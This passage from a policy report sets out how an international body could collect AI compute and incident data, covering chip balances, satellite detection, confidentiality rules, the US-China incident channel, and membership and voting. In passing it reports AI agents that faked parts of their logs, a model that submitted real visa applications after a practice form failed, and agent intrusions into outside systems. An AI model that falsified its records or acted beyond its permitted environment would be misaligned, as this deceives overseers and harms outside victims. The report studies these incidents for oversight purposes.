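| Parent models and test results | Everything filed | Parent models, and results on dangerous abilities | Parent models and non-sensitive results, after release |
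| Compute for all research and experiments | Exact figure | Totals for several companies | The same totals |
| What happened in an incident, when, and how severe it was | Full account | Full account, within days | Full account, after the 60-day report |
| Developer and model involved | Always | For mandatory reports | For mandatory reports, after 60 days |
| Safeguards that failed, and early warning signs | Full account | Lessons, without names | Lessons, without names |
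| Victim | Name | Name, to the victim's own government | Name, if the victim agrees |
| Employee who raised the alarm | Two or three named staff | Nothing | Nothing |

A range would give governments early notice of a large run without telling them exactly how far one developer had moved ahead of another. The secretariat should assume that a rival will eventually read anything it sends to 30 governments, because officials leak and governments spy on each other. The secretariat's own files would be a target too. National authorities could keep the addresses of data centres and show them to the staff on request, so that no single theft would expose every site.

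Publishing mandatory incident reports after 60 days would give the scientists who signed October's letter the public record they asked for. Voluntary reports are harder to handle. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and be fairly sure nobody will guess it, because there are so many pilots. There are so few frontier developers that a sentence about an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test might identify the company to anyone in the industry. The secretariat would sometimes have to wait until it had several similar cases, then issue one warning about all of them.

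### When a total gives a company away

Publishing only the total of companies' figures can still let one company closely estimate another's. Suppose three developers in one country report 60, 30 and 10 units of training compute, and the body publishes the total of 100. The second developer subtracts its own 30 and learns that the other two used 70 between them. The largest therefore used at most 70, which is within 17% of its true figure of 60.

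Statistical offices commonly guard against this with the p% rule. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total and withhold the total if the remainder is less than p% of the largest contribution. With p set at 20, the body must withhold the total in the example, because the remainder is 10, which is less than 12 (20% of 60). A fourth developer with 3 units would raise the remainder to 13, and the body could publish the total. The body could never publish the total for a country with only two developers, because nothing remains after subtracting both.

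Withholding one country's total is often not enough to keep it confidential. If the body publishes a world total of 400 and the other countries' totals add up to 300, anyone can work out the missing 100. The body would have to withhold a second country's total as well, or publish only the world total.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A world total for chips would still pass easily, because companies outside the top five own 29%, and the minimum remainder would be 5% even if one company owned a quarter of all capacity. National totals for training would fail much more often.

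The p% rule also assumes that companies do not share their figures with each other. If the second and third developers in the example did, they could calculate the first developer's figure exactly. And the rule tests each total separately, so it does not protect against readers who compare totals over time. Annual totals would be safer than quarterly ones, because if a quarterly total halves just after one company announces a new model, readers can guess whose training run has ended.

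### Competition law

Rival companies that share confidential plans can break competition law in both the United States and the EU, even if they never discuss prices. From a developer's planned training run, a rival can infer a good deal about when its next model will be released and how strong it will be. If two developers saw each other's plans, each might decide that it could train a smaller model without falling behind, and their customers would get worse products. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that safety justified their professional code's ban on competitive bidding.

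The IEA had a harder version of this problem, because sharing oil in an emergency requires rival companies to jointly decide where tankers should go. Congress gave oil companies a defence against antitrust suits in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which covered steps they took under government-approved agreements to carry out the IEA's plans for sharing oil and information. The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission monitored these agreements, and the companies had to keep full records of their meetings. The defence failed if a company had acted in order to injure competition.

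An AI reporting body could avoid most of the risk by having developers file separately and never showing one developer another's compute figures. Incident warnings are less sensitive, since a software flaw and its fix reveal little about business plans. Developers would need protection like the oil companies' if they met to agree on a joint response, especially if they agreed to slow down their training.

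### Sources for checking compute

To judge whether a country is using nuclear material peacefully, IAEA analysts compare three streams of information and look for contradictions. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes 24 tools that supply these streams: what governments declare, what the agency collects itself (mostly on inspections), and everything else, from news reports to tips from other governments.

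She assesses three of the tools in detail for use on AI. A database of public information is the most feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks it by relevance, then analysts confirm or discard it. Voluntary reports from developers come next, since companies already publish documents describing their models. Krawec rates itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre as the least feasible for now, because they would require a central body with the power to demand them. She would keep these lists confidential, as the IAEA does with governments' declarations.

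Chip sales set an upper limit on how much anyone can compute. Epoch AI estimates these sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' work (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures to show how many chips can be traced this way. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million, which is still a hundred times as many as the example run needed.

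Manufacturers' sales records would be more accurate, and a reporting body would need to ask only a few companies for them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

A chip register would go further by tracking each chip. The manufacturer would give every chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and the register would list the chip's owner and location. Buyer and seller would both have to confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips it had kept. Owners would also report chips they rented out, lost or scrapped. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some register of chip locations. The main weakness at the start would be relying on companies to declare the millions of chips they have already bought.

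Compute providers' billing records can help check a developer's report, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the customer cannot alter them. They add little when a developer owns its data centres and so keeps its own records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would check the notice before granting access to the chips. Providers would then control access as well as supply evidence, which is more than a data body needs.

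Satellite images can reveal data centres that nobody has declared. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They estimate the site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans and compare the result with building permits and company statements. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In another case, they estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. About 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

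By 3 December 2026, the group's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The analysts often cannot tell who is using a site because rental deals are secret.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. In one test, image-recognition software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected.

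The example run, which uses 10,000 chips for 70 days, is at the limit of what satellites reliably find. A site with 1,000 of the same chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days and might look like an ordinary office building throughout. Electricity records help narrow the search for large sites, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computation could be hidden, because an operator can change how much energy each operation takes.

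Employees can report things that satellites and meters don't record, such as a manager's instruction to label part of a training run as a failed experiment. They can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the body should look for supporting evidence before acting on a tip. Tips are especially likely to reveal a large secret project because so many people have to know about it. Smaller sites are harder to find this way too, because they employ fewer people.

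### A worked chip balance

A reporting body could combine these sources in a balance like the one for oil. Suppose chip sales and satellite images suggest that a company has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The company has declared training runs that add up to 6 × 10^25 operations.

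| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| What the chips could do in 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Minus declared training runs | 6 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | about 10^26 |

The company may have used the chips during the unexplained time to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, or some chips may have sat in boxes waiting for a power connection. The company could also have trained an undeclared model, since the unexplained time is enough for four runs the size of the example.

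Small errors in the inputs have large effects on this result. At 30% utilisation the remainder falls to about 6 × 10^25, and at 50% it rises to 1.3 × 10^26. Each change of ten percentage points shifts the remainder by more than the compute used in an example run. If the estimate of 50,000 chips were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the remainder could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26.

Logs can reduce the doubt. The 50,000 chips had 108 million chip-hours available, and the declared runs took about 42 million of them. If logs show that another 50 million went to serving customers, 16 million are left. That is enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of one example run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as compute accounting. The operator has to show only that enough chip-hours were not part of a large training run, and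 does not have to explain what every chip was doing. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, this company would have to account for all but 7 million chip-hours.

The balance works better for a data centre than for a developer. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a developer's balance would have to include everything it rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced outside estimates of the compute available to five leading developers, which the secretariat could compare with their declarations. A large gap would be reason to question the company, but not strong enough evidence to accuse it.

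### Asking about unofficial reports

The World Health Organization has rules for asking such questions. Governments adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic had shown that a country might be slow to report an outbreak. The regulations let the organisation use unofficial sources, such as news stories and reports from doctors, in four steps:

1. The organisation assesses whether the report is credible.
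2. It asks the government concerned to confirm or deny it.
3. The government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours.
4. If the government refuses an offer of help, the organisation may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

The organisation can keep a source's identity confidential if it has good reason. It cannot force a government to tell the truth, but an official who gives a false answer in writing takes a bigger risk than one who says nothing.

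An AI body could send the same kind of request after a news story, a tip from an employee, a complaint from a victim or a large gap in a chip balance. For example, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, the body could have asked every frontier developer whether its agents had connected to Hugging Face's servers over the previous few days. OpenAI's own alert came only on the 19th, so a direct question might have saved two or three days. Such requests would not have uncovered the Medicare breach, because there was no unofficial report to prompt one.

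Victims' records are the best check on incident reports, since victims have their own evidence of when the intruder arrived and what it took. If an incident harms nobody outside the company, the developer's logs are the only evidence, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. An honest developer could so unknowingly file a false report. Developers should keep a copy of their agents' logs where the agents cannot change it, and the body should be able to ask developers to preserve that copy.

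### Can better checks make agreement harder?

Each of these checks can reveal more than it is meant to verify. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote, regard this as an important obstacle to arms control in general. A country must open up to show that it is keeping its promises, which may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) applies the argument to AI. It begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections were also opportunities to spy. Each government had based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that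 year left out underground tests.

Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China that would require both to declare large training runs in advance and would prohibit undeclared ones. He thinks it could set off a feedback loop:

1. One government fears that the checks will expose its secrets, so it limits the data it provides.
2. The other government has less data and more doubt about whether its rival is complying.
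3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks would expose more, so the original fear grows.

Better technology can speed up the loop. An AI system that detects hidden training runs can also use harmless-looking data to work out, for example, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Governments must also worry about what a more capable system will later find in data they hand over now. The specimen compute form has this weakness, because a few years of quarterly chip-hours would show a rival how quickly a country can gather its chips for one project.

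The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes several technical ways to confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. In confidential computing, for example, both sides approve the software that performs a check, one side supplies the model and the other the test, and the chip releases only the result. The board also suggests tamper-detecting power meters and neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together. It concedes that confidential computing is probably not secure against every government. The most optimistic experts estimate that chips with built-in verification would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible.

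Daley wants a related property he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected side can confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a hostile state.

A second answer is that some evidence can be shared with little risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with strict limits on training, treats electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence. A rival government would learn nothing from a satellite photograph of a data centre that it could not learn using its own satellites. Starting with this kind of evidence would give both sides some assurance before either had to let inspectors in.

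The third answer concerns the political half of the loop. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The article is not a reply to Daley, who largely agrees that politics decides how much checking is enough. But it suggests that governments could break the loop by not judging every scheme by the cleverest evasion anyone can imagine, since no amount of access would satisfy that standard.

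Daley proposes testing possible evasions jointly before governments harden their positions, using methods agreed in advance and reporting results with their margin of error. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also lists the conflict between transparency and security as one of the main challenges, but still considers verification potentially workable.

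The feedback loop is a serious problem for a treaty that limits training, because one hidden run could give the cheater a decisive lead. It is a smaller problem for a body that only collects data. A missed run would make the body's figures wrong, but nobody would have given up a training run because they trusted those figures. Governments can therefore accept more doubt and ask for less access. Still, a government that suspects its rival of under-reporting will probably report less itself. The argument is weaker for incidents, because the specimen form already leaves out how an attack worked.

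### Which checks to start with

A data body only has to make its reports reasonably accurate and make lying risky, which it can do mostly with existing records. Verifying a treaty that limits AI training is harder because it requires showing that nobody trained a forbidden model anywhere.

| Evidence | A data body, from the start | A treaty with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' sales figures by buyer | A register of every chip, from factory to data centre |
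| Compute providers | Quarterly chip-hours with run numbers | Proof that the remaining chip-hours were not part of a large run |
| Buildings | Satellite images and public permits | Inspections, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms |
| Power and network | Each site's total electricity use | Sensors on the chips' power supply, and recordings of network traffic |
| People | A confidential channel for employees | The same, with interviews by inspectors |
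| Unexplained gaps | Requests for clarification, with a reply within 24 hours | Inspections at short notice, with agreed penalties |

The building checks come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which bases them on the IAEA's reviews of nuclear facility designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data going in and out of a group of chips, so that both sides could later check what the chips had done. Both methods need access to the site, which a data body would not have. The IAEA gained its widest inspection powers only after decades of work.

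Recent progress on sensors does not change this order. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training a model or answering questions. Software trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained forbidden training, even when the operator disguised it in any of five ways. This result is much better than the earlier one on power readings, but the earlier study tried to measure how much computation took place, while this one only had to detect a forbidden kind. A data body forbids nothing, so it would have little use for such a detector.

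Sales figures by buyer would be the hardest data to obtain for the early checks, because manufacturers keep their customer lists secret. The oil treaty exempts such lists from company reporting. Until governments require manufacturers to disclose these sales figures, the secretariat would have to rely on outside estimates and whatever developers volunteer.

The body could tell readers how far it had checked a figure without publishing the confidential evidence. Each public entry could carry one of three labels: declared by the developer, consistent with an independent compute provider's records, or consistent with outside evidence as well. At first, companies that train models in their own data centres would mostly get the lowest label. They could get a better one by letting an outside auditor compare their logs with their electricity bills.

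## Which countries and companies should belong

A country can help found a reporting body, supply data to it, see the data it collects, or vote in it. Most international organisations give each member all four roles, but there are reasons to separate them in an AI body. The countries with the most data are not the keenest to found one, and many countries that an incident could harm have almost no compute to report.

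### Who has the data

Most of the compute figures would have to come from the United States. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. In an incomplete sample of large data centres that Epoch AI published in 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power was also located in the United States, and 15% was in China. According to Stanford University figures cited in Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

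| Role | Who must fill it for the data to be useful | Who could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | A few governments willing to pay for staff | The United States and China |
| Supplying compute data | The United States and China; Taiwan for chip sales | Countries with no large data centres |
| Supplying incident data | Countries with frontier developers, and any country with a victim | Nobody |
| Seeing data | Every country for warnings; countries that supply compute figures for compute ranges | Countries that cannot keep files secret |
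| Voting | Countries whose companies fill in the forms, and some whose companies do not | Countries that supply nothing |

TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, is based in Taiwan, but Taiwan's membership would be awkward because it does not belong to the United Nations and China would object to any body that treated it as a state. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has "member economies" instead of member states, which allows Taiwan to belong as Chinese Taipei. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) already gets Taiwanese oil figures through APEC, and an AI body could collect chip sales figures in the same way.

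### A small group of host states

The smallest useful body would include only the countries where companies train frontier models. The United States and China would cover most of these companies, and a group of five or six could add Taiwan and one or two countries with large data centres. This design would collect the most data per member. Few governments would handle confidential figures, and each could see exactly what it received in exchange for its own.

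If the body had only two rival countries as members and either withdrew, the other would have little reason to stay. Other countries harmed by an incident would also have no seat. Australia, for example, would have had to rely on one of the members to pass on the news about its Medicare portal.

The United States and China have agreed on something like this for incidents, though not for compute.

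### The US-China incident channel

In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

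Both governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Both sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the single-page Chinese statement as light on details. Trump told reporters he would rather not share much with a country the United States was beating. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

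*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November speech by Bessent about the channel. He said it would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and he expected the two to exchange good practice on testing models before release.

Neither announcement defined an incident, set a deadline for warnings or named the offices that would send and receive them. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the channel's purpose. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would show that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country.

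Specialists have suggested different triggers for a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger is an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, while Chan's probably would not. Triolo's seems better for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings, since a government that finds a foreign intruder in its systems may suspect an attack long before anyone is hurt.

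The November meetings did not settle any of this. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, during the APEC summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Trump called minimal safety measures positive, but when a reporter asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation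 on AI.

The dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result, and the session may not have taken place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in December that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen either.

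Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. It is encouraging that those talks have survived many quarrels, but China called off a round in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. A channel for AI incidents could be suspended in the same way, during the kind of dispute when it would be most useful.

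### What the two governments could send

Even a well-designed channel is of little use if the governments lack the information they would have to send. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, argue that neither government yet gets this information.

Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would require such reports, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House safety accord commits companies to finding and fixing problems but does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

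China's government has broad power over technology companies, but it divides oversight of AI among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the national planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal logs or access to its newest models.

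A White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But Lee and Hedlin note that the task force is not a regulator, so somebody else would have to make its process binding. In China, national rules from 2025 already require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities (Colville, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). Beijing would therefore probably hear about a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, though perhaps not about a near miss.

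Hoefer describes a case that shows how much still depends on the companies. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. If the form had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government could not have warned China unless Anthropic had chosen to report the incident.

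Lee and Hedlin therefore want domestic reforms first. In the version of their article published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, they ask the United States for binding rules on testing and for independent auditors chosen and paid by an industry association or government agency. They ask China to divide the work clearly among its agencies and consider a task force like the American one. Triolo similarly puts national reporting duties first and an agreed threshold for notifying the other country second. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has also called for mandatory incident reporting and wants the two countries to align their definitions, according to The Free Press Journal.

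A government's signature is of little use to a reporting body until that government can make companies report. The body does not need to wait for both countries to finish their reforms, but it should ask every new member which law or agreement it will rely on to obtain its data.

### A club that others may join

A second design starts with like-minded governments and admits others later. It could begin quickly because the founders would not have to negotiate every field of the reporting form with a rival. The Finnish-Norwegian call offers an obvious list of founders.

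The International Energy Agency (IEA) began with the sixteen countries that signed its treaty in 1974. France thought the agency too confrontational towards oil producers and did not join until 1992, and the agency managed without it.

An AI reporting body would have much more trouble operating without the United States, China, Britain and France, which were not among the call's first 22 signatories. The United States and China have nearly all the frontier developers, so the founders could collect reports from victims and publish warnings, but their compute register would be almost empty.

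The European Commission is a partial remedy, because it has signed the call and can already demand compute figures for models intended for the European market, which include most leading American models. But the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information only with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements, so it could not simply forward its files to a new international body. It could more easily publish totals or send warnings without company names.

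A club led by the United States, which Altman proposed in July, would have far more data, but China would be less likely to take part. Chinese officials could reasonably regard the club's requests for chip-hour figures as American intelligence gathering.

The IEA's rules also show how a membership condition can become outdated. Only OECD members may join, and they must be able to meet the treaty's obligations, such as holding emergency oil stocks. The governing board then votes on the application. The OECD condition made sense when wealthy democracies imported most of the world's traded oil. Now it excludes China and India, which are among the largest importers. Both take part as "association" countries, without a vote, and India asked for full membership in 2023.

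The body should set its own membership test rather than copy another organisation's list of members. It could admit any government that has submitted complete reports for a year. This test is relevant to the body's work, and China could pass it without changing its political system or its alliances.

### Universal membership

The third design would admit every country, probably through the United Nations. It suits incident reporting because an AI agent can harm people anywhere, and local authorities often have the best evidence of what it did. China would find this design easier to accept, since Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in AI regulation.

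The United States would find it harder to join. Trump said at the APEC summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A body that only collects data would not regulate anyone, but American officials might expect it to start. Without the United States, a universal body would have the same empty register as the club.

Secrecy is another problem. No developer would want 193 governments to see even an approximate compute figure for its next training run. Most of those governments would have no compute data to offer in exchange, so the countries that did would give much more than they received.

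The body could have different members for incident data and compute data. Every country could report incidents and receive warnings, but only countries that supplied compute figures could see the compute register. This would avoid the worst weaknesses of both open and restricted membership. For example, a small country that hosts little training compute could learn that a foreign AI agent had broken into one of its hospitals. The register would still need the United States and China, and no membership rule can make them join.

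### Counting votes

Founding members would also have to decide how much influence a country with most of the world's compute should have. The IEA's treaty gives each country three general votes and divides another 100 in proportion to oil consumption. An ordinary decision needs 60% of all the votes and half of the general votes cast. In 1974 the United States had 48 of the consumption votes, so it held 51 of 148 votes (34%) and could not block an ordinary decision alone.

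Suppose an AI body used the same formula but divided the 100 votes by compute. The United States might get 70, China 15 and everyone else 15 between them. The result depends heavily on how many countries join:

| Members | United States | China | All others | Can the others outvote the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 14% | 30% | No, even with China |
| 30 | 38% | 9% | 52% | Only if China and nearly all the others agree |
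| 193 | 11% | 3% | 87% | Easily |

With ten members, the United States and any four allies could pass a decision even if China and all the other members opposed it. With 30 members, the United States could block a decision with the help of one ally that had four votes, the standard three plus one for compute. Neither the United States nor China would accept a universal body, in which 136 countries with no frontier compute would hold 408 of the 679 votes, just enough to change the reporting form for the few countries that had to fill it in.

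A double majority is a common way to balance large and small members. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, uses one when its council votes. A proposal needs 60% of the participating countries as well as countries that provide 60% of the money. With compute in place of money and 30 members, the rule would work out as follows:

| Who is in favour | Share of members | Share of compute | Result |
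|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 97% | 30% | Fails |
| The United States and 17 allies, against China | 60% | At least 70% | Passes |
| China and 17 allies, against the United States | 60% | At most 30% | Fails |
| Only the United States and China | 7% | 85% | Fails |

The rule would protect small countries from a deal between the United States and China. But China could always lose a vote to the United States and never win one against it, so the rule would not help bring both into one body. Replacing the compute test with a veto for any country that has at least 10% of the world's compute would treat the two equally, but it would cause frequent deadlock.

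Deadlock would do less damage to a data body than to most institutions, because the existing reporting form would stay in use. The IEA requires unanimity to impose new obligations that its treaty does not specify. An AI body could likewise require unanimity to add fields to its form, and decide the budget and other routine matters by majority vote. It would not need to vote on changes to the compute threshold if the threshold adjusted automatically each year.

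### Reasons to join

The body should send urgent warnings to everyone, even though early warnings are the most obvious benefit of membership. If an AI agent is exploiting a flaw in widely used software, it can move to computers in any country that hasn't fixed the flaw. Members could also get fuller accounts of incidents and a chance to question the body's staff.

Access to the body's analysis would attract governments that cannot produce their own. Few countries could afford specialists to read technical reports on AI agents that fake their logs. Such access would attract the United States much less, because it lacks information about China, and analysis of American incidents will not provide that.

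Access to chips would be a much stronger incentive. Belfield proposed an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A country that wants to build data centres but cannot make its own advanced chips would be unable to import them if it refused to join.

The plan would give the two countries that matter most little reason to join. The United States designs most of the chips and would enforce the rule rather than be subject to it. China is trying to do without US-designed chips. Bessent said in November that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, was the best one China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. AsiaOne reported that in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced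 chips, including chips they rent in other countries. China would have good reason to see a membership rule about chips as another export control.

Using chip supply as an incentive would also affect what governments report. A country that might lose its supply over an unfavorable report has a reason to send a favorable one, even if it is inaccurate. Belfield's incentive suits an agency that certifies safety rules, but a body that collects data would do better without it, at least until it can check reports well.

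### Countries without frontier developers

Most member countries would have no frontier developer, but they should contribute information as well as receive it. They can supply records from banks and hospitals that AI agents have harmed. Some will also host data centres for foreign companies and could report the chip-hours used there.

The main obstacle for small governments is staff. They may not have enough people to run a contact point around the clock, but neighbours could share one. Caribbean states might run a single office, with a named person in each country to receive its messages. The body should waive fees for poor countries, since a missing report from a victim harms everybody more than an unpaid fee does.

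Countries that do not host frontier developers also need some votes, because otherwise the host countries could agree to narrow the definition of an incident until their own companies had little to report.

### Companies

Any design would need companies to report, because they have the records. They could also report voluntarily from a country that had not joined. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach without any treaty, and nothing obvious would prevent American developers from sending incident reports to a body their government had declined to join. This would be the quickest way to get American data, although the companies would choose what to send. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies already decide how, when and what to report after a breakout.

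Companies would also be useful as advisers. The IEA has an Industry Advisory Board of oil companies, which helps it plan for emergencies. Developers could advise an AI body on its reporting form, including which fields are ambiguous and how long a calculation takes, as long as they never saw one another's entries.

Full membership for companies is harder to justify. It has a precedent in the International Labour Organization, where each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. But the employer delegates represent millions of employers, and worker delegates with opposing interests can vote against them. Frontier AI has perhaps ten important developers. If they had votes, they would be voting on their own disclosure rules, with no organised group of victims to oppose them.

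### Who would represent each country

Energy ministries deal with the IEA, and agriculture ministries deal with AMIS. Few governments have a ministry for AI, so it is unclear which official would represent each state. In the United States, the Treasury Secretary leads the talks with China, the Commerce Department runs the testing centre, and Michael, at the Department of War, is designing the reporting process. He Lifeng, who leads for China, is an economic official, and the two governments prepared the November dialogue through their trade consultations, according to United Daily News.

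Each country's choice of representative would affect what information the body receives. A trade official may treat a compute figure as something to bargain with, and a defence official may classify it. A regulator who receives incident reports every week would probably be the most useful representative, but in many countries that person cannot commit the government to anything.

Each member should probably name two people. A senior official would vote and answer for missing reports. A technical officer would send the data and receive warnings, with permission to contact any ministry directly. Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email suggests that appointing the technical officer is more urgent.

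## Legal basis, host organisation and funding

Once governments have agreed who will belong to a reporting body, they need a founding instrument, the text that legally creates it. This could be a treaty, a decision by an existing organisation, a UN resolution or a few lines in a summit declaration. The choice affects how soon the body can start work and whether reporting to it is mandatory.

### What the founding text must settle

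In a treaty, "shall" makes reporting an obligation, while "may" leaves the choice to each government. The text must also say who has to report, because treaties normally bind governments, but companies hold the records.

The body needs legal personality, which is the capacity to act in its own name, so that it can hire staff, rent an office and sign confidentiality agreements. Otherwise, a government or another organisation has to do these things on its behalf.

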